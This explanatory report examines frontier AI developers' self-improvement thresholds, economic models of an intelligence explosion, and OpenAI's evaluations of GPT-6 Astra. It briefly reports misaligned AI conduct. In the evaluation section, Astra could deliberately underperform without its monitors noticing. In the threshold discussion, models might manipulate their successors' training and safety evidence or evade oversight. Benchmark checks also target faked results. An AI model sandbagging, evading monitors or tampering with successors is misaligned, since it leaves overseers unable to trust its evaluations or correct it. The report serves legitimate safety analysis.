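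The doubled rate has to hold against two baselines: the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Anthropic added an explanation in July. Suppose the fastest earlier pace was ninefold, but the easy ideas then ran out and people working alone would now manage only threefold. If AI brings the pace back up to ninefold, it has doubled the rate of progress, because a ninefold gain equals two successive threefold gains (3 × 3 = 9). Anthropic would still not count this as crossing the threshold, because progress is no faster than it used to be.

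Anthropic's reason is that such a trend might well continue at a steady pace instead of accelerating further, and the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement. That makes sense if the concern is a runaway process, but it also means AI could come to account for half of the company's progress without triggering this part of the threshold. Anthropic concedes that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and it changed the wording in both April and July.

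The new duties are broad but less strict than a halt. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic commits to pursuing the relevant goals in a public roadmap, including keeping logs of all critical AI development work and using AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models. Anthropic also says every frontier developer at this point should be able to argue, for instance, that even an insider with full access could not use its models to cause a catastrophe. It does not promise to meet that standard alone, but it would delay its own development to do so if it were clearly in the lead. If its competitors all had strong safety measures, it would delay until its own were at least as good.

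### Google DeepMind's two research levels

Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (17 April 2026), which seems to be the latest, has two critical levels for machine-learning research. Google reaches the acceleration level when it has used a model to speed up AI development and AI progress has become substantially faster than in the past. Google DeepMind does not put a number on "substantially". Google reaches the automation level when a model can do all the work of any Google team that improves AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

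For both levels, Google DeepMind requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. The company must approve the safety case before external release and before "high-risk" internal deployment, but not before further development of the model. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) explains that the company extended these reviews to internal use because models at these levels might take actions that nobody directed, and because it would probably build them into its own process for developing AI.

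For dangers that come from misuse, such as cyberattacks, Google DeepMind requires this kind of review only before external release. OpenAI's table reverses this, so cyber capability triggers safeguards for internal use and research capability does not. Each approach makes sense for a particular danger. OpenAI seems to have had in mind a model that breaks out of its controls, and Google DeepMind a model that helps to build its successors, though a strong research agent could do both.

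Google DeepMind also recommends security levels from a scale by RAND, a US research organisation: level 3 for acceleration and level 4 for automation. It adds that level 4 makes sense only if the whole industry adopts it. The company can also decide that weaker security is adequate, for example because it matches what competitors do with similar models.

| Framework in force | Threshold | Kind | Main duties that affect internal use |
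|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, version 2 | High: help equal to a strong engineer for each researcher | Uplift | Security controls, possibly more |
| OpenAI, version 2 | Critical: a superhuman research agent, or five times the 2024 pace for months | Task or outcome | Halt development until a Critical standard exists |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Models could replace all research staff, or progress doubles | Task or outcome | Pursue roadmap goals and publish risk reports |
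| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Acceleration: progress well above historical rates | Outcome | Safety case for high-risk internal use, security level 3 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.1 | Automation: any research team's work | Task | Safety case for high-risk internal use, security level 4 |

### Tasks, uplift and outcomes

A task threshold describes work that a model can do, an uplift threshold describes how much faster or better people work with it, and an outcome threshold describes how fast AI progress becomes. As the table shows, companies can set even the same kind of threshold very differently. Anthropic would cross its threshold if AI tripled the rate of progress over all of its baselines, while OpenAI's lagging indicator would require a fivefold pace. OpenAI would then have to halt development, whereas Anthropic would have to pursue its goals and report on them.

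Task thresholds can give the earliest warning, because a developer can test a model before anyone relies on it. The warning comes later if the task is broader. OpenAI's 2023 definition covered a single kind of project, so a model could meet it while people still did most of the research. Google DeepMind's automation level covers everything that any of its research teams does, and a model that can do all that may already have been contributing heavily for a long time.

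These thresholds miss help that falls short of the whole task, such as doing many small, well-specified jobs. When a threshold's description contains a word like "fully", a developer can also easily argue that its model falls below it. The developer only has to find one part of the job that the model does badly, such as noticing that a project is no longer worth pursuing. Anthropic's experience with the entry-level threshold suggests that uncertainty can also lead a developer to act sooner. Anthropic could not confidently show that its models were below that threshold, so it started publishing sabotage reports early.

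**Uplift thresholds** count the help that task thresholds miss, including everyday coding assistance. However, a company cannot measure how much a model helps its researchers until they have used it, so internal deployment has usually begun before the company can measure uplift. A developer can estimate uplift from tests beforehand, but that again means measuring tasks and guessing how much they would help researchers.

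OpenAI's baseline will also become harder to use each year. To measure the uplift directly, OpenAI would have to compare its researchers with people who work as they did in 2024. By late 2026, few of its researchers will have worked that way recently, and new employees may never have done so. The company could ask people how much time they save, but a researcher who writes code three times as fast may spend the saved time waiting for compute. OpenAI could cite the faster coding as evidence that the model is High, or the waiting as evidence that it is not, and the definition does not settle which to use. The definition is also awkward to apply to agents that run their own projects, because the company gets more research done without any individual researcher getting faster.

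**Outcome thresholds** do not require anyone to predict correctly how the acceleration will happen. Google DeepMind expects it to come from systems of several models that people have integrated into their workflows, so a test of one model could easily miss it. But outcome thresholds give a later warning, as in Zvi's calculation about OpenAI's lagging indicator. Anthropic reduces the delay by counting an expected doubling as well as an observed one, although an expectation is easier to dispute than a measurement.

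A developer can also attribute faster progress to something other than AI. Frontier companies keep buying more compute and hiring more people, so they will nearly always have another explanation. Anthropic partly guards against this by requiring only that AI be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. Developers have more room to argue about how to measure progress, because no agreed scale exists for AI capabilities as a whole.

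Outsiders would find this difficult to check. Google DeepMind reserves the right to judge its research levels partly from information about its own progress. This is reasonable because no other group is likely to put much more effort into using its models for AI research. But the company then holds the most informative evidence and would also have to act on it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside commentary, welcomed the update overall but criticised its reliance on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

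All three kinds can miss a model that does a large share of the research at a steady pace, fails at a few tasks, and makes no individual researcher dramatically faster. Such a model could still have many opportunities to interfere with its successors. Anthropic has a separate threshold for this situation, based on how much people rely on an AI system, what it can access, and whether it is moderately capable of autonomous action and deception. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first to systems used extensively inside AI companies, where they could manipulate the training of the next models and the evidence about whether those models are safe. Google DeepMind similarly introduced a lower level for stealth and situational awareness in April 2026. Once a model might be able to get around basic oversight, the company periodically reviews the risk from misalignment, including in high-risk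 internal use, even if the model has not accelerated research.

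## Why such a model might speed up AI progress

OpenAI expected a High model to speed up its research at once, but it warned of an intelligence explosion only at the Critical level. Both expectations go back to an argument that I. J. Good, an early computer scientist, published in 1965. Good argued that a machine cleverer than any person could design even better machines, so there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) disputes that certainty. Even if machines did all the research, progress could still slow down, because the difficulty of finding improvements might grow faster than the machines' ability to find them.

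Good started from a machine that was already ahead of people. A High model can do one kind of research project on its developer's code, so it takes more steps to get from there to a rapid acceleration. The argument has five premises:

1. Research labour limits AI progress.
2. A High model supplies that labour in many copies.
3. The copies' work makes the next model a better researcher.
4. New ideas do not become harder to find fast enough to damp the cycle.
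5. Compute for experiments does not become the bottleneck.

If only premises 1 and 2 are true, a High model gives its developer a one-off speed-up at most. All five have to be true for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips.

### Premise 1: research labour limits AI progress

A developer can improve its models by using more compute or by improving its software. "Software" here means everything except compute, including algorithms, training data and techniques that get more out of a finished model. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, assume that each has supplied about half of recent progress. Researchers and engineers produce the software half. Frontier companies have been growing their staff two- to threefold a year, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collected, which suggests that extra people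 make a meaningful difference.

One objection is that people account for a fairly small part of what a developer spends. If a company divides its budget efficiently, adding 1% more of an input raises output by 1% times that input's share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, so 10% more labour would produce only about 3% more research. The former OpenAI engineer who called nearly every other cost a rounding error beside compute would presumably put labour's share even lower. A related objection is that most progress in algorithms is really progress in data, so cleverer researchers would not help much without better data to train on.

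The spending argument is sound for small changes at current prices. It is a much weaker guide to what would happen if research labour became very cheap, because companies would reorganise their work to use more of it. People also make or select much of the data, and models can help with this. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports on a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. One participant from a frontier company described using internal AI tools to generate about a thousand reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train, which was far more than he could have made by himself.

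So labour is only one of the limits on progress. If software progress doubles in speed while compute grows at its usual pace, overall progress becomes one and a half times as fast. OpenAI's lagging indicator for Critical is progress at five times the 2024 pace, which would require software to improve nine times as fast if compute growth did not change.

### Premise 2: a High model supplies that labour in many copies

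A company needs months to recruit a good researcher, but it can start another copy of a model whenever it has free chips. If more efficient software halves the compute each copy needs, the company can run twice as many copies on the same chips.

However, each copy can do only part of the job. Toner and colleagues divide the job roughly between scientists, who decide which experiments to run and interpret unexpected results, and engineers, who write the code and keep the runs going. At the time of the workshop, AI helped most with the engineering. If people still do the rest at their old speed, their work soon accounts for most of the time a project takes.

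A short formula gives the size of the effect:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

Here *f* is the share of the work that AI takes over, measured in the hours people used to spend on it, and *s* is how many times faster AI does that share. Suppose a project used to take people 100 hours, and agents now do 60 hours of that work ten times as fast. The agents need 6 hours and the people still need 40, so the project takes 46 hours, a speed-up of 2.2 times. If the agents take over 90 of the 100 hours, the project takes 19 hours, a speed-up of 5.3 times.

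| Share automated (*f*) | Speed-up if that share goes ten times faster | Speed-up if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2.2 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 |

A fivefold speed-up requires *f* to be at least 0.8 even if the automated part takes no time, and about 0.89 if that part runs ten times as fast. Once the agents are fast, the last few percent matter a great deal, since raising *f* from 0.9 to 0.99 raises the maximum speed-up from tenfold to a hundredfold. This is a good reason to treat full automation as a different situation from very extensive automation.

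One objection to the formula is that it assumes a company always needs the various tasks in the same proportions. In practice, the company could run many more experiments instead of having a senior scientist think hard about which one to run. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, allows for this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. At σ = 0, the proportions are fixed and the ceiling is 1/(1 − *f*), as in the last column of the table. For σ between 0 and 1, this ceiling is raised to the power 1/(1 − σ). Tadepalli uses σ = 0.61, so automating 90% of the work gives a ceiling of about 370 instead of 10. The result therefore depends heavily on σ, and the value 0.61 comes from an Epoch AI model of automation across the whole economy, not from observations of AI research.

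The other reply is that *f* rises. According to Toner and colleagues, each new generation of models has been able to do tasks that previously needed a person. But raising *f* takes better models. More copies of the same model raise *s*, which helps only with tasks the model can already do. Tadepalli illustrates this with Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Standard economic models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Radford, which is hard to believe.

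### Premise 3: the copies' work makes the next model a better researcher

OpenAI's own example of a High task fits this premise well, because the model trains a successor to edit codebases better. The harder question is how much better the successor has to be. Cunningham and colleagues describe a loop in which better algorithms produce a more capable model, the model makes research more productive, and the research produces better algorithms. They measure the strength of the loop by multiplying three numbers:

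- how much algorithms improve for a given increase in research effort
- how much research effort effectively increases when models become more capable
- how much more capable models become when algorithms improve

If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates by itself.

They set the return to research effort at 1, because both algorithmic efficiency and research effort seem to have been tripling each year. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's scale that combines the results of many benchmarks. A model gains about 6.5 points on it when effective compute grows by a factor of 2.7, so each extra point would have to make research about 15% more productive (1/6.5 ≈ 0.15) for the loop to sustain itself.

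Cunningham and colleagues roughly estimate that the actual gain is 9% a point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in productivity from using Claude. Spread over 16 points, a fourfold gain is 9% a point, compounded. At 15% a point, the gain would have been more than ninefold. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff very likely overestimated their gain, in which case the true figure is below 9%.

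But an average over 16 points can hide a rising trend. If the first eight points raised productivity by only 20% in total and the overall gain was fourfold, the last eight must have added about 16% each, which is just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the return has probably been rising, and they do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future. They also have almost no direct evidence on the return per point, which they would need to tell a steady 9% from a rising one.

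A loop could also be strong for a while and then stall, because AI improves some parts of the work and not others. A kernel that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can only get twice as fast, however many agents work on it. Similarly, if two processes each take half the compute needed to train a model, and agents cut the compute for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Further improvements to that process can save at most another 0.5 units. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" of this kind, mostly where a program can easily check the result. They are less confident that agents would find the major ideas behind, say, a model that learns efficiently in unfamiliar surroundings.

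Narrow progress might spread. A system working only to improve a benchmark score might find a way to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with much more than that benchmark. A High model is more likely to do this than a kernel optimiser, since the definition of High requires open-ended work. But choosing the data for a known kind of training project can count as open-ended, and a model that does this well may still be no help in deciding which kind of project to try next.

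### Premise 4: new ideas do not become harder to find too fast

In most fields, researchers have to work harder and harder to keep up the same rate of progress, and economists have documented this in industries from agriculture to semiconductors. AI research has used up some easy gains too. Developers have already removed duplicated text from their training data and corrected the balance between a model's size and the amount of data it trains on.

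Harder ideas do not by themselves stop the cycle, because the research workforce in this scenario consists of software and grows as the software improves. What matters is which effect is stronger. A simple feedback model compares them. Let *A* be the level of software, and suppose that AI does all the research, so that research labour grows in proportion to *A*. Then:

growth rate of *A* is proportional to *A*^(λ − β)

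λ measures how much extra labour speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, since researchers who work at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. β measures how much harder further improvements become as *A* rises. The ratio *r* = λ/β is the number that most of the literature argues about, and each doubling of *A* takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. The table below sets β at 0.5.

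| λ | *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings, if the first takes one month |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.07 | 13.9 months |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 10 months |
| 0.6 | 1.2 | 0.93 | 7.5 months |
| 1 | 2 | 0.71 | 3.3 months |

Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1, because each improvement adds more to research than the next one requires. If *r* is below 1, progress continues, but each improvement takes longer than the last. The difference between values just above and just below 1 is smaller than the word "explosion" suggests. Ten doublings, which make software about a thousand times better, take 7.5 months at *r* = 1.2 and 14 months at *r* = 0.8.

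When *r* is above 1, the formula implies infinitely many doublings in a finite time. At λ = 1, the doublings take 1 month, then 0.71, then 0.5 and so on, and all of them fit into about 3.4 months. This is impossible because a computation needs some minimum number of steps, so software can't keep improving forever. Davidson and Houlden therefore add a ceiling, between 6 and 16 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above the software that first automates AI research. They base part of this estimate on a comparison with people. They assume that training such a system would take about 10^28 operations, while a human brain learns over a lifetime with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching the brain would thus gain four orders of magnitude, and better data and learning methods could gain more. They say that much of this is guesswork.

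In their model, *r* falls steadily to zero as software approaches the ceiling. If *r* starts at 1.2, it drops below 1 a sixth of the way to the ceiling. From then on progress slows, although it may still be very fast by today's standards.

#### Estimates of *r*

Researchers estimate *r* by comparing how quickly software efficiency improved in the past with how quickly research effort grew. An *r* of 1.4 means that software efficiency doubled 1.4 times each time cumulative research effort doubled. Tadepalli collects several estimates. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, then at Epoch AI, studied computer chess in 2024. In a 2025 Forethought report, Eth and Davidson compared several areas of AI and concluded that an intelligence explosion driven by software alone was plausible. Later that year, Ho and Whitfill published new estimates for Epoch AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*.

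| Estimate | Central value of *r* | Range | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues, 2024 | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 | Computer chess |
| Eth and Davidson, 2025 | None | 1–4 | Efficiency gains in several areas against growth in inputs |
| Davidson and Houlden, 2025 | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 | Computer vision, with adjustments |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Computer vision |
| Ho and Whitfill, 2025 | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Language models |
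| Cunningham and colleagues, 2026 | 1 | None | Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency and research effort |
| Tadepalli, 2026 | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Efficiency gains against growth in staff |

Most of the ranges include values both above and below 1, so they are consistent with progress either speeding up or slowing down. Ho and Whitfill warn that the data and assumptions in this debate are less reliable than most people realise, and they would prefer experiments to further analysis of the same history. One difficulty is deciding whose effort to count, since counting only a company's own staff leaves out what the company learned from universities and competitors.

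Davidson and Houlden's figure of 1.2 depends heavily on judgement. They start with an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 1.4 for computer vision. They double it to 2.8 because more efficient training also yields more capable models, and raise it to 4 to account for techniques that developers apply after the main phase of training. They then lower it to 3 because compute for experiments would stop growing, to 1.7 because researchers would no longer get a fresh supply of easy ideas with each larger generation of hardware, and to 1.2 because they expect returns to worsen by 2030. The doubling is a compromise between estimates of 1.7, from small machine-learning experiments, and 2.5, from studies of human productivity. If the later steps stayed the same, using 1.7 would give a final figure of 1.0, and using 2.5 would give 1.5.

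Tadepalli argues that a single *r* combines two things that need to improve together: efficiency, which is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already handle, and capability, which is the share of research tasks it can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans limit the pace of research, while if only capability improves, the company spreads the same chips over more tasks without gaining any workers. The efficiency return is the 1.07 in the table, and the capability return is 3.45, which looks comfortably high.

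That second figure depends on METR's time horizons, which measure the length of tasks, in human working time, that a model completes with 50% success. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli calculates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. This assumes that a task's length determines whether AI can do it. That is doubtful for the tasks likely to remain, such as deciding to abandon a line of research, which may take an experienced scientist only ten minutes.

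In Tadepalli's simulations, an intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of 200,000 random draws from the plausible range of inputs. Tadepalli does not regard this figure as the probability of an intelligence explosion. The simulations are more useful for showing that the largest source of uncertainty is the rate of efficiency progress. Knowing the true rate would remove 45% of the uncertainty, more than everything else combined, and published estimates range from about 9% to more than 200% a year.

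### Premise 5: compute for experiments does not become the bottleneck

An idea for improving a model is of little use until someone tests it, and tests need chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an Epoch AI estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If a company suddenly had a million excellent AI researchers but no more chips, most of them would be waiting to run experiments. Running the AI researchers would also take up chips, leaving fewer for experiments.

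Epoch AI has argued that if insight and experiments are complements, meaning that each is of little use without the other, an acceleration could last only until compute ran short. How soon that would happen depends again on σ, this time between research labour and compute. If the two count equally and σ is below 1, even unlimited labour can speed up research by a factor of at most 2^(σ/(1 − σ)), which is 2 at σ = 0.5, 4 at 0.67 and 32 at 0.83. If σ is 1 or more, there is no such limit. Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* uses a value of about 0.83 and gets a maximum of roughly 30. A company could make several years' progress in a few months before reaching a limit of 30, but would hardly notice an acceleration that stopped at 2.

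Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Chips have become much cheaper relative to researchers' wages, so a company that can easily substitute one for the other should have bought far more compute per researcher. In the paper's basic version, σ is 2.58, which means labour can replace compute quite easily.

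They then adjusted for experiments on larger models needing more compute. When they counted how many near-frontier experiments a company could run, instead of its raw compute, they got −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments. In that case, progress could explode only if algorithms became easier to improve as they got better, and then even a fixed human workforce would have produced an explosion. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible. They do not claim to know which version of the estimate is right.

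Neither number deserves much weight. No company published its research compute for these years, so Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on one press report about OpenAI in 2024. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs that year. A wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio stayed constant over the decade. But if it changed, both results could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong, because it was calculated as if the number of frontier experiments had stayed the same throughout.

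The best argument against a compute bottleneck is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If researchers find a way to train a given model with half the compute, they can run twice as many experiments of that size on the same chips. This helps less with experiments near the frontier. As Whitfill and Wu point out, a more efficient company also trains a more powerful frontier model, so its largest experiments use up as much of its compute as before. The benefit then depends on how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If results at a thousandth of the full scale were reliable, a company could run a thousand experiments with the compute it now needs for one. Human researchers already learn from small experiments to some extent, so this would remove the bottleneck only if AI systems became steadily better at it than people are.

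Past efficiency gains give some reason for doubt. Gundlach and colleagues, whose 2025 results Tadepalli uses, retrained older models with and without particular innovations. They accounted for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale supplied a factor of about 2,700, which leaves a factor of only 2.6 for changes that help equally at any size. If that pattern always holds, better software would achieve much less without growing compute. But the pattern could also be a historical accident, as Cunningham and colleagues suggest, because researchers had more compute every year and looked for methods that would use it. With a fixed supply of chips, they might have found other methods.

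Researchers seem to think that labour can make up for a lot of missing compute. In interviews for *AI 2027*, a well-known forecast, they estimated that having a tenth of the compute would slow their progress by only 40%. Another survey asked five researchers to imagine that 30 AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, replaced every human researcher. They estimated that AI would progress 2 to 20 times faster, with an average of about 5. These are guesses about a situation that nobody has experienced, but they suggest that people who work with limited compute every day expect it to slow an acceleration, not prevent one.

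The supply of compute also keeps growing. More capable models bring in more revenue, which pays for more chips, and Cunningham and colleagues treat this as a separate feedback loop. It is slower than the software loop because it requires building data centres. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### What experts expect

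Participants in the CSET workshop agreed that an intelligence explosion was possible and worth preparing for, but they agreed on little else. Among those with strong views, one group expected rapid progress towards a high degree of automation and very advanced capabilities, while the other expected slower progress and a much earlier plateau. Some observers compare AI research tools to spreadsheets, which changed office work without setting off a runaway process.

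Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will settle the matter, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. If agents came to write nearly all of a company's code and progress stayed steady, one group could say that the remaining tasks had always been the bottleneck, and the other could reply that agents would take over those tasks next.

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than people at frontier companies. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, since 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part, and ten of the 25 came through personal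 recommendations and a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Forecasts seem to have become bolder since then, though they are hard to compare. In a METR study of August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, and the median for a group of forecasters with strong track records was 8%. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic gave a 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without help by the end of 2028. Clark's forecast concerns ability rather than the pace of progress, so it is compatible with those in the METR study. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier companies called on the US government to prepare to "pace" automated AI research. *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (Fist, Khan and colleagues, 2026) takes the letter to imply that the companies are close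 to full automation. These employees see evidence that outsiders do not, but they also work where belief in rapid progress is common.

### Does High start the cycle or shorten the road?

The most dramatic published forecasts are about a later stage than High. Davidson and Houlden think there is about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. They start from the survey's scenario, in which 30 fast AI systems replace each researcher. They estimate that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times as fast, with a median of 8.

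Most of the headline result comes from that initial jump. If software normally supplies half of all progress, an eightfold speedup in software progress produces four years' worth of total progress in a year, even if the pace never increases further. The feedback adds less, because under the median assumptions each doubling of software takes about 97% as long as the last. Applying the 60% figure to a High model therefore assumes that the model can replace the whole research staff, which is in dispute.

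A High model that does 60% of the work ten times as fast would make research labour 2.2 times as productive. Davidson and Houlden assume that software progress increases only with the square root of how fast the researchers work, because compute for experiments limits it. On that assumption, software would improve about 1.5 times as fast, and four years of progress would take about 2.7. If the model did 90% of the work, software would improve 2.3 times as fast, and the same progress would take about 1.7 years. These gains are large for a company in a race, but they come from a single increase in speed. If the remaining work leads to full automation, the High model will have made it happen sooner.

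A model at High would start the cycle only if each later model sped up research again, by more than enough to offset the research's growing difficulty. This can happen before research is fully automated. Cunningham and colleagues' condition is that each point of capability adds about 15% more research, however much of the work people still do. Tadepalli's condition depends on how fast the human share of the work shrinks, but that share need not reach zero. By Cunningham and colleagues' measure, the cycle had probably not started by the middle of 2026, but the estimate was within a factor of two of the threshold and rising.

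How much a High model speeds up progress depends mainly on how hard the remaining human tasks are for the next few models. If judging ideas and interpreting strange results are only somewhat harder than the work a High model already does, *f* could go from 0.6 to 0.9 to 0.99 within a few generations. Under the speed-up formula alone, progress would then accelerate even with *r* slightly below 1, and it would matter little in practice whether the High model had started the cycle or only brought it closer. If those tasks need something that current training does not supply, a company could have a High model for years, release better models somewhat more often, and still depend on a few dozen people to decide what to try.

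## What tests and company records show so far

On 17 November 2026 OpenAI gave GPT-6.2 Astra a High rating in AI self-improvement, which none of its earlier releases had received. Eleven weeks before, it had decided that the previous version, GPT-6 Astra, did not reach High. OpenAI based both decisions on its 2025 definition, which concerns how much a model helps researchers, so they do not show whether either model can do the open-ended tasks that OpenAI described in 2023. Outside tests suggest that the models of mid-2026 could handle the engineering in a research project but were poor at choosing what to try and at judging their own results.

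### OpenAI's five tests of GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the model on 3 September, covers five tests of self-improvement. OpenAI introduced these tests with the model's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to replace two older ones. Scores on one, Monorepo-Bench, were getting too close to the maximum to tell models apart. The other, OPQA, contained problems that were impossible to solve under the test conditions, so some of the low scores were the fault of the test.

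| Test | What the agent has to do | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|
| Internal research debugging | Find and fix 41 real bugs from OpenAI's own experiments | Share of bugs solved |
| KernelGen 1P | Write correct, fast kernels for OpenAI's own hardware | Correctness, and speed against a baseline |
| NanoGPT | Make a small language model train faster on one H100, a powerful Nvidia chip | Share of the baseline training time saved |
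| PostTrainBench Lite | Improve a small open model on a given benchmark, with one H100 and five hours | Share of the gap to a reference model closed |
| MLE-Bench Revised | Solve 72 Kaggle-style problems | Percentile rank among strong AI-generated solutions |

The debugging test is the closest to real work at the company. Experienced researchers had needed hours to days to fix each bug. OpenAI expects debugging to be an early sign of research ability because it requires a lot of searching through code and records but no new infrastructure. Six tasks go further by testing whether a model can rediscover misaligned behaviour or faulty training environments without a hint about what to look for.

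Astra scored 78.05%, or 32 of the 41 bugs. This was meaningfully better than GPT-5.6 Sol but below OpenAI's indicative threshold, the score it treats as a sign that a model may be High. Each bug is worth 2.4 percentage points. If the 41 were a random sample of the bugs that OpenAI's researchers run into, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's true success rate would be about 63% to 88%.

OpenAI reports only that Astra "performs strongly" on the kernel test and can work within unfamiliar hardware constraints. The test checks for shortcuts, such as doing the calculation on a different processor or faking the benchmark result.

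NanoGPT has a simple scoring rule:

score = (baseline time − agent's time) / baseline time

A score of 0 means no improvement, and a score of 1 would mean that training takes no time. The best human solution scores 72.38%, so it trains in 27.62% of the baseline time, or about 3.6 times as fast. Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI cautions that success on such a small setup does not show that a model could design and run training at frontier scale.

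It is also hard to tell from the time saved what kind of idea was responsible. *An apple picking model for AI R&D*, an essay on the LessWrong forum, illustrates this with a public contest to speed up the same sort of training. People contributed fundamental changes, such as a new training method called Muon that cut the time by 21%. The contest's records list four recent improvements as partly the work of AI systems. An agent could get a good score by combining many small adjustments, which may run out sooner than new methods do.

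PostTrainBench Lite is about post-training, the stages that follow the main phase of training. The agent gets one of three small open models and one of four benchmarks, which makes twelve combinations. It chooses the data, the training method and the settings, and can use intermediate results to guide its next experiment. The score is:

score = (agent's result − base model's result) / (reference model's result − base model's result)

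The reference is a model that has already had instruction training. If the base model gets 20% on the benchmark, the reference gets 70% and the agent's version gets 55%, the agent has closed 35 points of the 50-point gap and scores 0.7. OpenAI counts anything above 1 as 1, so an agent gets no extra credit for beating the reference. Another model checks attempts for cheating, such as training on the test questions, and gives a zero to any attempt that involves it.

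PostTrainBench Lite is the test closest in form to OpenAI's 2023 example of a High task, in which one model trains another on more diverse data. But in PostTrainBench Lite the model doesn't choose the goal or the measure of success, and it works in a clean environment instead of the company's production codebase.

For MLE-Bench Revised, OpenAI kept the most informative problems from the original test and added contests from 2025 and 2026. Agents can submit up to three times and see their score after each attempt. OpenAI compares the results with solutions that AI produced using extra computing power, so a high percentile does not mean a model beat the people who entered the contests. OpenAI says the new version is more informative than the old one but also closer to saturation.

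OpenAI treats all these results as a lower bound. It also found that Astra could underperform on purpose without its monitors noticing, which makes a low score weaker evidence of inability than it would otherwise be. Testers had pushed the model to evade the monitors, so the finding is not evidence that Astra held back on the research tests.

### Two ratings in eleven weeks

OpenAI concluded in September that GPT-6 Astra did not reach High in self-improvement. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) rates GPT-6.2 Astra as High, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, which the company released at the same time. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz found the rating unsurprising and credited OpenAI for admitting it "rather than dodging".

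OpenAI called GPT-6.2 Astra the first High model it was deploying externally. This wording leaves open whether a model the company used only internally had reached High earlier.

The September decision already looked close. Three days after the Astra card, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached its goal of building an automated research intern, which it defined as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Noam Brown, a senior researcher at OpenAI, had previously told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human intern for most tasks.

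The two September statements are compatible, because the High threshold refers to a strong mid-career engineer, who is more capable than an intern. But the definition concerns the total help that researchers get, and an intern-level model that runs through the night, in as many copies as a researcher can supervise, might help as much as one good engineer. None of the five tests compares researchers who have the model with researchers who don't, so OpenAI has to use its judgement to turn the test scores into a rating.

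METR (2026), an outside group, had examined GPT-5.6 Sol before that. It did not believe that the model would enable fully automated AI research or that it met OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, because it did not consider its own measurements of the model robust. Both of these levels require much more ability than High does, so a model could fall short of them and still be High.

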